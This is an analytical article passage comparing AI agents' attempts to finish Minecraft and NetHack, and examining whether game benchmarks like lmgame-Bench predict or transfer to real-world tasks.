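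Plancraft also gives the agent a goal and all the materials it needs. Puzzles like this don't test how an agent decides which items to keep for later. In NetHack, the hero may find a can of grease thousands of turns before reaching Medusa's island, when nothing on the screen suggests a use for it. The agent has to decide whether to keep the can without knowing if the hero will get that far.

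## Attempts to finish Minecraft from start to end

To kill the Ender Dragon, a Minecraft player has to collect ingredients hours before using them and keep them safe until then. Crafting puzzles like Plancraft's don't require this. In September and October 2026, three projects reported that their agents had killed the dragon, and a fourth agent played for 141 hours without killing it. The four agents had very different amounts of help, so comparing their times is a poor way to judge which planned best.

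### The stages and what they depend on

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, count thirteen dependent steps between an empty inventory and the dragon's death. In outline, the player has to:

1. Work up from wooden and stone tools to iron ones. Iron also makes a bucket and, with flint, a lighter.
2. Build a doorway of obsidian, a black rock that forms where water meets lava, and light it. This opens the way to the Nether.
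3. Find a fortress in the Nether and kill blazes for their rods. Each rod makes two portions of blaze powder.
4. Kill Endermen, tall creatures that teleport, for their pearls.
5. Combine powder and pearls into Eyes of Ender, using one of each per eye.
6. Throw eyes into the air and use their flight to find a stronghold, an underground structure.
7. Fill the twelve sockets of the stronghold's portal with eyes and enter the End, where the dragon lives.
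8. Destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon, then kill it.

The tools and the Nether portal must be made in a strict order. Blaze rods and ender pearls don't depend on each other, so a team can split up and collect both at once, but a shortage of either prevents the team from finishing the game. Twelve eyes of ender require six rods and twelve pearls, plus a few spares because thrown eyes sometimes shatter.

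Players can also take shortcuts. They can make a portal without a diamond pickaxe by pouring water over lava in the right shape, and skilled players can kill the dragon with exploding beds while its crystals are still standing.

### Voyager and agents that write code

For years, researchers treated finding a single diamond as a hard goal. DreamerV3 needed about nine days of continuous play to find one, according to Scientific American, while expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. In the same article, the computer scientist Jeff Clune named the Ender Dragon as an even bigger target.

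Language agents took a different approach, starting with Voyager in 2023. NVIDIA's *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough* describes it as a bot built with GPT-4 that plays Minecraft autonomously. One part of Voyager proposed a suitable next task, and GPT-4 wrote a program to carry it out. If the program worked, the agent saved it in a library for later use. Voyager's model therefore wrote its own skills, unlike CodeHack, which used skills that people had written for NetHack.

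Its programs ran on Mineflayer, a free JavaScript library for Minecraft bots. PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, the library's documentation, describes it as a high-level interface. A program can read the player's health, inventory and surroundings, and can order actions such as walking to a point, digging out a block, crafting or attacking. Mineflayer supplies no strategy, but it does reveal ore behind solid rock. Hidden information of this kind greatly raised scores in EviCraft.

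Faldor and colleagues note that the long-horizon results from Voyager and its successors mostly concern obtaining tools, such as a diamond pickaxe. None of those agents also had to get through the Nether and the End.

### Four runs compared

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, had GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft through ordinary computer control and livestreamed it. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* and Beebom's *GPT-6 Astra Spent Hours Farming Potatoes in Minecraft* describe the run and quote Vals AI's posts about it, but don't give the difficulty, seed or cost.

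Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind put four copies of Gemini 4 Argon in one world, each with its own player. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* gives the figures for that run. Another project, AI Bengineering, used mostly Claude Opus 5 and gave it 37 ready-made tools.

The last agent, by the engineer Ronak Malde, combined Astra with Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. According to ASCII.jp, Astra set the current goal, Jev chose the next action (such as moving, digging or attacking), and Mineflayer carried it out. Jev kept choosing actions while Astra revised the plan, so the player never had to stand still.

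| | Astra (Vals AI) | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents | Claude Opus 5 | Astra with Jev |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interface | Ordinary computer control | Programs the agents wrote for Mineflayer | 37 high-level tools | Listed actions, run by Mineflayer |
| World | Not given | Random seed | Not given | Seed chosen in advance |
| Difficulty | Not given | Easy | Normal | Peaceful |
| Help supplied | Apparently kept its items on death | Route-finding plugin, exact data on nearby blocks | Ready-made tools | Planned route, known coordinates |
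| Time | 141 hours | 27 h 14 min | 3 h 56 min | 8 min 43 s |
| Cost | Not given | About $520 | About $93 | About $0.97 |
| Outcome | Lost its ingredients and stalled | Killed the dragon, 605 deaths | Killed the dragon, one death | Killed the dragon |

Malde's agent was nearly 190 times as fast as the Gemini team, but most of the long-term planning had happened before the game began. Malde had chosen the seed and the route in advance, so the agent didn't have to search for anything. Blazes don't appear on Peaceful difficulty, so it can't have collected blaze rods in the usual way. The chosen seed probably has an End portal already filled with eyes of ender, which is extremely rare in a random world. Astra made 35 calls and Jev 131.

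The Opus 5 agent made 388 tool calls, compared with the Gemini team's 2,783 programs. It also played on a harder setting and died only once. Its tools may explain most of the difference, as CodeHack's skills explained much of GPT-5's progress in NetHack, but Opus 5 could also be the better player.

Press reports give several prices for the Gemini run, all from the same paper. Running the four players until the dragon's death cost about $520, at an introductory discount of 50 per cent. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* gives $810 for the whole session, which includes a day of activity after the win and a fifth agent, the Observer, that monitored the game without playing. Without the discount, that total is $1,620. The figure comparable to Opus 5's $93 is therefore $520, or $1,040 at the normal price.

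Two projects claimed a record. Vals AI wrote that Astra had got further in Minecraft than any other AI system, and Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra supera a otras IA en Minecraft* (2026) repeated this on 17 September. But the Opus 5 agent had killed the dragon on 15 September, so the claim can only be true of agents that play through ordinary computer control. Faldor and colleagues call theirs the first autonomous completion, to their knowledge, that used only standard Mineflayer, with no scouted seed and no other game-specific tools written by people, conditions that exclude both earlier wins.

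### How the Gemini team spent 27 hours

Each Gemini agent wrote a short program, ran it, and read back text about its position, health, inventory and any errors. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, long enough to walk somewhere and mine some ore. The agents therefore made decisions on roughly the same scale as CodeHack's skills, but had to write the code for each one.

The agents received one paragraph of instructions about the game, which gave them the goal of killing the dragon. They also received general instructions, the same for any task, to check the result of every action, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory. These general instructions are useful for a long project but contain no Minecraft strategy.

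Gemini's training data included a lot of information about the game. The agents also had a web search tool, but they probably didn't use it to look up advice during the game, because none of their programs made a network request and they didn't mention a web source in their chat.

| Event | Time since the first program |
| --- | --- |
| Nether portal lit | 1 h 42 min |
| Fifteen pearls in a shared chest | about 5 h 30 min |
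| Stronghold located | 10 h 46 min |
| End portal open | 13 h 17 min |
| Last crystal destroyed | about 26 h 35 min |
| Dragon killed | 27 h 14 min |

The team located the stronghold with a calculation that experienced players also use. One agent, janesick, threw an eye from each of two places and recorded the direction in which it flew. If P₁ and P₂ are the two places on a flat map, and u₁ and u₂ are the directions of flight, the stronghold lies near the point where the two lines cross:

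P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂

Solving for the distances t₁ and t₂ gave a point 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the portal room. The estimate needed only two throws, which matters because an eye of ender can shatter on each one.

By 13 hours 17 minutes, the agents had gone through the whole chain of tools, ingredients and portals. They spent the remaining 14 hours on a single fight, which they could retry after every death.

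Together the four players died about once every three minutes, or once every 11 minutes each. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) lists the main causes as ordinary monsters (351 deaths), the dragon (69), drowning (67), falling into the void (57) and lava (47). Some of the falls were deliberate, because the dragon sometimes got stuck and the agents found that it reset if everyone left the End. Once, all four jumped into the void within six minutes of one another to reset it.

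In NetHack, the first of these deaths would have ended the game. The run is good evidence that the agents could keep pursuing a goal through hundreds of failures, but not that they could avoid fatal mistakes for thousands of steps.

The fight also seems to show a large knowing-doing gap. Any Minecraft guide includes the fact that the crystals heal the dragon. The agents had the portal open after 13 hours, but none of them pointed out that the crystals kept restoring the dragon to full health until auratian did, about 21 hours into the run. It also worked out that they could reach the crystals by stacking dirt beside each pillar and climbing up. Destroying all ten then took 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

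Gemini almost certainly had this fact in its training data. Faldor and colleagues don't report asking the model about it separately, so the agents may have known about the crystals but thought they couldn't reach them. Either way, the agents took hours to find a plan that needed only dirt and bare hands.

### The creeper and the potatoes

Before its loss, Astra built a semi-automatic blaze farm in the Nether and collected six blaze rods, enough for all twelve eyes of ender. It then found a forest where Endermen live and got three ender pearls, so it needed about nine more.

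Astra put these ingredients in a chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes, then destroyed the chest and the bed where Astra would return after dying. Vals AI records that Astra discovered the loss only later. Astra spent the next several hours doing little except farming potatoes.

Whether using the chest was a mistake depends on a game setting. Players normally drop everything when they die, so storing valuables is sensible, and the Gemini team did the same with its pearls. But in a note quoted by Beebom, Astra reminded itself to carry critical items "with keepInventory", a setting that lets players keep their belongings when they die. If that setting was on, carrying the ingredients would have been safe, and the chest only added a risk. Avoiding that risk would have taken very little planning, because Astra only needed to apply one rule that was apparently already in its notes.

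The potatoes are better evidence about long-term planning. Vals AI wrote that Astra "appeared defeated", and Tom's Hardware described a lapse in motivation. Infobae cautions that such behaviour doesn't show that Astra feels frustration or sadness. The question for planning is why it didn't start collecting again. The blaze farm and the forest were presumably still there, so a second collection should have been faster than the first, and Tom's Hardware exaggerates when it compares the loss to resetting the game to zero. Astra needed some food for the trip, but hardly several hours' worth.

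One possible explanation is that Astra's plan no longer included the dragon. If Astra relied on its own notes to keep track of a game this long, the notes it wrote after the explosion may have been mostly about creepers, chests and the potato field. It may also have lost its way to the Nether portal.

A third possible reason for an agent to stay near home is poor vision, which makes it hard to tell plants from monsters. Astra mistook sugar cane for a creeper, and warned itself not to waste another night "chasing dark pink pixels", which were pigs.

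Vals AI could test these explanations if it has a save from just after the explosion. It could start several copies of Astra from that point, remind some of the goal, give others directions to the portal, and give a third group a text list of nearby objects, then see which ones return to the Nether.

### The recovery of the twelve eyes

The Gemini team nearly had a similar disaster. On the way to the stronghold, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender. Dropped items vanish after five minutes in Minecraft. A teammate, bulicame, was 8 metres away, and both auratian and janesick sent it the exact spot and the minute the eyes would disappear. It picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes left.

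The team planned well over those few minutes. The agents remembered a rule about dropped items, used it to work out a deadline, and passed that deadline to a player who could get there in time. They also stood to lose hours of work, since bringing blaze powder back from the Nether had alone taken more than six hours.

The agents were less careful before the accident. They drowned repeatedly, yet one of them carried every eye of ender. Splitting the eyes among several agents would have limited the damage, and they had hours to think of it.

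The rescue is also a poor comparison with Astra's loss, because the eyes were intact, a teammate was close by, and Mineflayer supplied exact coordinates. Astra played alone, and nothing was left to pick up by the time it noticed the explosion.

An earlier setback for the Gemini team is closer to Astra's loss. While the team was collecting blaze powder, janesick burned to death carrying twelve of it, and a fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items. After the fireball, auratian posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause and a fix. They then went back to collecting. Astra also wrote down a lesson after its loss, but it didn't resume the work.

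Having teammates may explain the difference. An agent that has lost track of the goal can recover it from the others' messages, and teammates also correct false reports. One second after dying, janesick announced that it was coming back with twelve portions of powder, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Astra had no teammates, only viewers on Twitch who urged it to hurry up.

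### What a single run can prove

One genuine success shows that the task is possible, and the evidence that Gemini's win was genuine is strong. The server log records the achievement for killing the dragon, and Faldor and colleagues kept every program and chat message and found no use of server commands. The Observer also reported no cheating, but it was another copy of Gemini, so the recorded log and the researchers' own review of a sample are better checks.

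The win therefore shows that a language agent can get from an empty inventory to the dragon without a human-made plan, at least on Easy difficulty and with exact data about its surroundings. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen remains much harder, and Astra's run is the only one of the four that tried it.

A single win is very weak evidence about how often the same setup would succeed. Suppose the true success rate is p. The chance of winning n runs out of n is pⁿ, so the lowest success rate that would still produce such a streak at least one time in 20 is:

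p = 0.05^(1/n)

By this method, one win in one run gives a lower limit of 5 per cent on the success rate, so the Gemini team might win nearly every time or only once in 20 attempts. Ten runs would cost about $5,200 with the discount, and winning all ten would raise the lower limit to 74 per cent. Similarly, Astra's single failure is compatible with a success rate as high as 95 per cent.

These limits hold only if nobody picked the run because it succeeded. Faldor and colleagues state that their run was the first they launched. The published figures for the Opus 5 and Jev wins don't include the number of earlier attempts. This could matter a lot, because a project with a 5 per cent success rate has a 64 per cent chance of at least one win in 20 attempts.

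The four runs also can't show which part of an agent mattered, because no two of them differ in only one respect. Astra's failed run and the Gemini team's winning run differ in the model, the number of players, the interface and probably the rule about losing items. Google DeepMind could learn more by repeating its own run with one agent instead of four, or with Mineflayer limited to blocks the player can see.

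*Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for memory. Its system saves the pictures, actions and results from each part of the game, with short text descriptions the agent can search. For example, Astra can use a cave's coordinates to look up an earlier visit and open the original picture to check what was there. The agent also keeps its current plan in a file so it can resume after its context fills up.

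With this memory, Astra reached 16 of the 24 milestones on the way to killing the dragon, compared with 12.7 for the best of the other systems tested. Because the model was the same, this difference is much better evidence that memory helps than anything in the four runs.

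## Do game scores predict performance on real tasks?

Killing the Ender Dragon has no practical value. Researchers report such results because they take them as evidence about useful work, such as repairing software or running a long project. They may mean any of several things by this, and each needs different evidence:

- Models that do well in games also do well elsewhere. Testing this requires scores for many models on games and on other benchmarks.
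- A model that does badly in long games will fail at long real tasks. Testing this requires long real tasks, and models that are about equally capable in general but differ in their game scores.
- Practice at games makes a model better at other work. Testing this requires a training experiment, with a comparison model that practised something else.

### Six popular games and twenty other benchmarks

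*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six well-known games, all far shorter than NetHack. The player pushes boxes onto targets in *Sokoban*, fits falling pieces together in *Tetris*, merges numbered tiles in *2048* and lines up sweets in *Candy Crush*. The other two are *Super Mario Bros.* and *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game about finding contradictions in testimony.

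Experimenters can switch parts of the harness on and off. The perception module turns the screen into text, and for the four puzzle games it reads the positions of objects directly from the game's internal data. The memory module keeps recent moves and adds written lessons from past mistakes. A third setting controls whether the model reasons at length before it acts.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the scores with and without the perception and memory modules. These are the results for an ordinary model and for the strongest reasoning model, each on the game's own scale:

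| Game | Random play | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with harness | o3 alone | o3 with harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 987 | 1,028 | 2,047 | 1,955 | 3,445 |
| Tetris | 10.2 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 31 | 42 |
| 2048 | 100.4 | 70.4 | 106.7 | 128.2 | 128.0 |
| Candy Crush | 116.5 | 59.0 | 147.3 | 106 | 647 |
| Ace Attorney | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 16 |

Most of o3's scores come from a single run because the model was expensive. Across the models that accept images, 60 per cent of results were better than random play without the harness, compared with 86.7 per cent with it. The average gain from the harness over ten models was statistically significant in every game except Super Mario Bros.

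In 2048, however, the memory module mainly stopped weak models from playing worse than chance. It raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 44.6 to 98.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 57.8 to 102.5, while random play scores 100.4. o3 also generated the written lessons for every model, so a weaker model's score with the harness partly reflects o3's ability to analyze the game.

Hu and colleagues then compared the rankings of eight models in the games with their rankings on 20 other benchmarks. Sokoban rankings were strongly similar to those for maths and coding. Tetris and 2048 rankings were similar to those for pattern puzzles, Candy Crush rankings to those for coding, and Ace Attorney rankings to those for a language test. The researchers left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much from run to run.

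### Why the rankings agree

Five of the eight models reason at length before answering. With the harness, those five all scored above zero in Sokoban, and the other three scored zero. Reasoning models also tend to lead in maths and coding, so this difference could explain most of the correlation.

Suppose another benchmark also puts the five reasoning models first, but the order within each group is random. The average rank is 3 in the reasoning group, 7 in the other group and 4.5 overall. The expected correlation between the two rankings is the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups:

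expected correlation = [5 × (3 − 4.5)² + 3 × (7 − 4.5)²] / 42 = 30 / 42 = 0.71

A correlation of about 0.7 between scores on Sokoban and a maths test could arise simply because training a model to reason improves both. That training may well improve planning, but the correlation can't show whether the scores rise because of better planning or something else the training improves.

Eight models is also a very small sample. With so few, chance alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.74 or stronger, positive or negative, about 5 per cent of the time, and Hu and colleagues calculated 100 correlations, one for each pairing of five games with 20 benchmarks.

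They also tried to predict each game's ranking from the models' rankings in language, physics, vision, maths and coding. For Tetris, maths and coding had the largest weights, at 1.98 and 2.22. When they replaced language and physics with knowledge and puzzles, the maths and coding weights fell to 0.01 and 0.46, puzzles had a weight of 6.56, and the prediction improved. A formula with six adjustable numbers can fit eight models' rankings in many ways, so the weights are poor evidence about which abilities a game requires.

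A better analysis would remove the effect of general capability. If G is a game score, P a separate test of planning and C a general index, the remaining correlation between G and P is:

r(GP, given C) = [r(GP) − r(GC) × r(PC)] / √[(1 − r(GC)²) × (1 − r(PC)²)]

A game can correlate strongly with a planning test and still add almost nothing to what the general index already predicts about planning. For example, if the game and the test have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.9 with the index, the correlation between them after controlling for the index is −0.05.

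The same problem affects any comparison between BALROG and a general measure such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A researcher interested in planning would do better to use the NetHack or Boxoban score than BALROG's average, because the average includes little long-horizon play.

### GPT-5 in software and in NetHack

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes on tasks that mostly involve software. A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent, which would still leave GPT-5 at nearly three hours.

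GPT-5 scored 1.78 per cent in NetHack when it had to choose every command itself. This score and its 50 per cent time horizon have different units, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a rough conversion is possible. GPT-5 left the first level in only about a third of its games. A practised player usually finds the first staircase within minutes, so GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon for that goal would be a few minutes at most.

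Permanent death could explain much of this gap. A programmer who breaks something can usually restore the previous version, while a NetHack player can't. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those mistakes. If mistakes are independent, its chance of getting through n steps is:

chance of success = [1 − e(1 − r)]ⁿ

Two agents could plan equally well but have very different chances of finishing a long task, because one is better at repairing its mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on one step in 100 and can't repair any has a 0.004 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. If it repairs 99 mistakes in 100, its chance is 90 per cent.

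An agent can fix a mistake only if it notices it, and software gives much better feedback than NetHack does. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe a software agent that edits code, runs tests and uses the results to decide what to do next. A failed test often points to the faulty code. A NetHack player who leaves good armour behind gets no warning, and may die hundreds of turns later with no message connecting the two events.

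Software agents also work in larger steps. They can search thousands of files with one command or write a script to repeat an operation. Creus Castanyer and colleagues allowed at most 50 turns per problem in their software test, compared with the 5,000 steps in GPT-5's NetHack games. A software task that takes a person three hours may therefore require fewer decisions from the model than exploring a small part of a NetHack dungeon.

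AI companies train models extensively on code, using automatic tests to reward correct programs. But a model may have read the whole NetHack wiki without practising the game. A small model that practised using ready-made skills nearly matched GPT-5's score with the same skills, so some of GPT-5's weakness probably comes from a lack of practice.

The action interface alone accounts for a large part of the gap, since GPT-5 got much deeper once it could use skills. Scores in Craftax vary even more with the set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.3 per cent with the game's own text description and 15.8 per cent with a grid of symbols and maximum reasoning effort. Both set-ups used a harness with a structured memory and strategic advice for each floor. With the plainer harness, Sol levelled off near 11 per cent. Any prediction of Sol's performance at work would therefore depend on which Craftax score was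 used.

GPT-5 can complete fairly long software tasks despite a very low game score. The score may still predict performance on real work that is more like NetHack, with irreversible actions, hidden information and long delays before a mistake becomes visible. For instance, an agent that manages a company's inventory can't undo a large order once it has paid for the goods.

Some real work also requires long series of small actions. Cupiał and colleagues compare NetHack's single steps with the mouse clicks and keystrokes of a computer-use agent. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found much shorter horizons for operating a computer from its screen than for software and reasoning tasks. A model's horizon evidently can vary greatly between kinds of work, so a NetHack score might predict performance at operating a computer even though it didn't predict GPT-5's performance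 in software.

A direct test would take models with similar general scores and give them long tasks in which some actions can't be undone. If the models that scored higher on NetHack also did better on these tasks, and that advantage disappeared when the models could restore an earlier state, that would be good evidence that NetHack measures something relevant to such work.

### What a small model learned from Sokoban and Tetris

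*lmgame-Bench* also tested whether training a model on games improves its other abilities. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on one of two simplified games. The Sokoban levels had one box and a ten-move limit. The Tetris board was four cells by four, and the player couldn't rotate the pieces.

They then tested the model on other tasks. In Blocksworld, it had to rearrange three blocks into a given stack. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, BIRD requires turning a question into a database query, and WebShop is a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that fits a description. These are the success rates:

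| Test | Before training (%) | After Sokoban (%) | After Tetris (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban, 6×6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8×8 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two types | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, as a list of numbers | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, drawn as a table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
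| GSM8K, one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

The Blocksworld results are the most revealing because the puzzle is the same in all three rows. Sokoban training more than tripled the success rate when the blocks were drawn as a table, but made no difference when the same blocks were described in words. If the model had become better at planning, it should have improved in both formats. It more likely became better at reading positions from symbols, which Sokoban also requires.

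The 12-point WebShop gain, which looks like the best evidence for a benefit outside puzzles, was measured with prompts that required the model to write out its thoughts before each answer. The gain was smaller with direct answers. The untrained model scored 37.9 per cent on WebShop, and a version trained on Sokoban with direct answers scored 43.8. With 256 test tasks, the standard error of that 5.9-point difference is about 4.3 points, so the smaller gain could easily be chance.

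Much of what the model learned from practising Sokoban may also have been how to handle the required format. Before training, it solved 21.1 per cent of the small levels when it answered directly, not far below the 24.2 per cent it reached after training with written thoughts.

In slides on their work, Hu and colleagues respond to this objection by pointing out that the trained models beat the untrained one in both formats on Blocksworld drawn as a table. That is a fair reply for this task, because the untrained model solved at most 12.8 per cent of the puzzles in either format, while the model trained on Sokoban with written thoughts solved 29.5 per cent when it wrote out its thoughts and 23.1 per cent when it did not.

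The model's score on school maths didn't improve, though at almost 90 per cent it had little room to. Its score on BIRD fell from 25.0 to 17.5 per cent, a drop of about twice the standard error. Training on Sokoban may therefore have made the model worse at writing database queries, although Hu and colleagues describe the result as a lack of transfer. When they trained it on an equal mix of Sokoban and GSM8K, it improved at both but ended slightly behind the models trained on only one.

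### Training on a hundred games

A single tiny game may be too narrow to teach anything general. In September 2026, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 games at once, including mazes, arcade games, and short tasks modelled on MiniHack and Craftax. They used the same method to train two other copies, one on 100 maths problems and one on 100 coding problems. This design is much stronger than a comparison with the untrained model alone, because any reinforcement learning might improve how a model reasons.

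The untrained model solved 56.0 per cent of the problems in Reasoning Gym, an automatically generated collection covering areas such as algebra, graphs and geometry. The coding version solved 59.0 per cent, the maths version 62.3 and the games version 63.5. The games version also improved on the problems that weren't game puzzles, so the benefit wasn't limited to games.

Its lead over the maths version is fragile. It was only 1.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.4 to 2.0. That interval reflects chance in which problems were in the test, but not chance in training, because each version was trained only once. The lead also depended on how long answers could be, and the maths version was ahead when the limit was 2,000 or 8,000 tokens.

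The comparison with the untrained model is clearer, but the gains didn't extend to competition maths or to SWE-bench, which asks models to repair real software:

| Test | Before training (%) | After 100 games (%) | Change in points, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning Gym | 56.0 | 63.5 | +7.4 [6.6, 8.3] |
| Competition maths | 78.6 | 78.4 | −0.1 [−2.5, 2.2] |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.6 | 7.2 | −2.4 [−4.8, 0.0] |
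| SWE-bench Pro | 8.0 | 8.9 | +0.9 [−1.6, 3.3] |

Part of the Reasoning Gym gain may come from shorter answers. Before training, 22.6 per cent of the model's answers hit the length limit, compared with 6.5 per cent afterwards. This 16-point fall is more than twice the gain in accuracy, so finishing more answers could in principle explain the whole gain. Training on maths and code also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so shorter answers can't be the only reason the versions differ.

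Scores on SWE-bench, the closest of these tests to long practical work, show no sign of a benefit from training on games. A small benefit is still possible because the intervals are several points wide and a model that solves fewer than one problem in ten is poorly suited to the test. So far, training on short games, each capped at 512 steps, has improved performance on puzzles with a single answer but not on long tasks.

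Other studies report wider transfer. *Play to Generalize* (2025) trained a model on visual games and found improvements on tests that combine pictures with maths and other reasoning. Training on two games worked better than training on either alone. *SPIRAL* (2025) had models play competitive games against themselves and then tested them on maths and science questions.

Hu and colleagues question SPIRAL's baselines because its starting scores for one DeepSeek model on two maths tests were much lower than those DeepSeek had published. If a baseline is too low, perhaps because of the prompt or the answer format, training can appear to improve reasoning when it has only corrected that problem.

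*Stratagem* (2026) makes a different criticism of self-play, that rewarding only wins strengthens tricks that work in one game as much as reasoning that would work elsewhere. Its method gives extra reward to games in which the model's reasoning is abstract and adapts during play. The paper reports especially strong gains in competition maths, whereas the model trained on 100 games gained nothing there. The different rewards might explain the contrast, but so might the models, the games or the baselines.

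Limited transfer also occurs outside games. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies training on maths, reports that there is still active debate over how far training transfers beyond its subject. In the lmgame-Bench experiments, training on school maths did little or nothing to improve performance on Sokoban and Blocksworld.

### Arguments for and against using games

Games have some advantages over exam-style benchmarks. Phan and colleagues note that success on knowledge tests doesn't always carry over to interactive settings. In a game, each action changes what the agent faces next, and a program can score thousands of decisions without human graders. Hu and colleagues add that thousands of game environments already exist, so researchers can find one for almost any ability they want to study.

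Setting up a game costs little, but playing a long one like NetHack many times is expensive. Shorter games cost less to run, so they can be repeated more often, but they lack the length that made games attractive as tests of planning.

Fresh random seeds protect generated games from leaked answers, but games with a fixed script, such as Ace Attorney, need other protection. Hu and colleagues asked 11 models to reproduce text from the game's first two cases, and the models that reproduced the script most closely also tended to score higher in the game (r = 0.77). After the researchers changed the names, paraphrased the background and told the models to justify each choice, the correlation between script recall and game score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 in a group of six models.

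The correlation was no longer statistically significant, and they conclude that it disappeared. But with only six models, a correlation of 0.62 could still reflect a good deal of memorisation.

The most serious objection is that games demand skills that real work doesn't. In Super Mario Bros., the harness pauses the game for the model, which then names an action and how many frames to hold it. In one example, a model correctly decided to jump over a pipe but couldn't work out how long the jump should last. This kind of error lowers a model's score but would matter in very few jobs.

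Some parts of a game can also be much harder than others. Hu and colleagues tried *Pokémon Red*, which AI companies have used to show off new models, and found that the battles were too easy and navigating from the screen was too hard. A score for progress through the whole game would mostly measure navigation, even though a player also has to build and manage a team over many hours.
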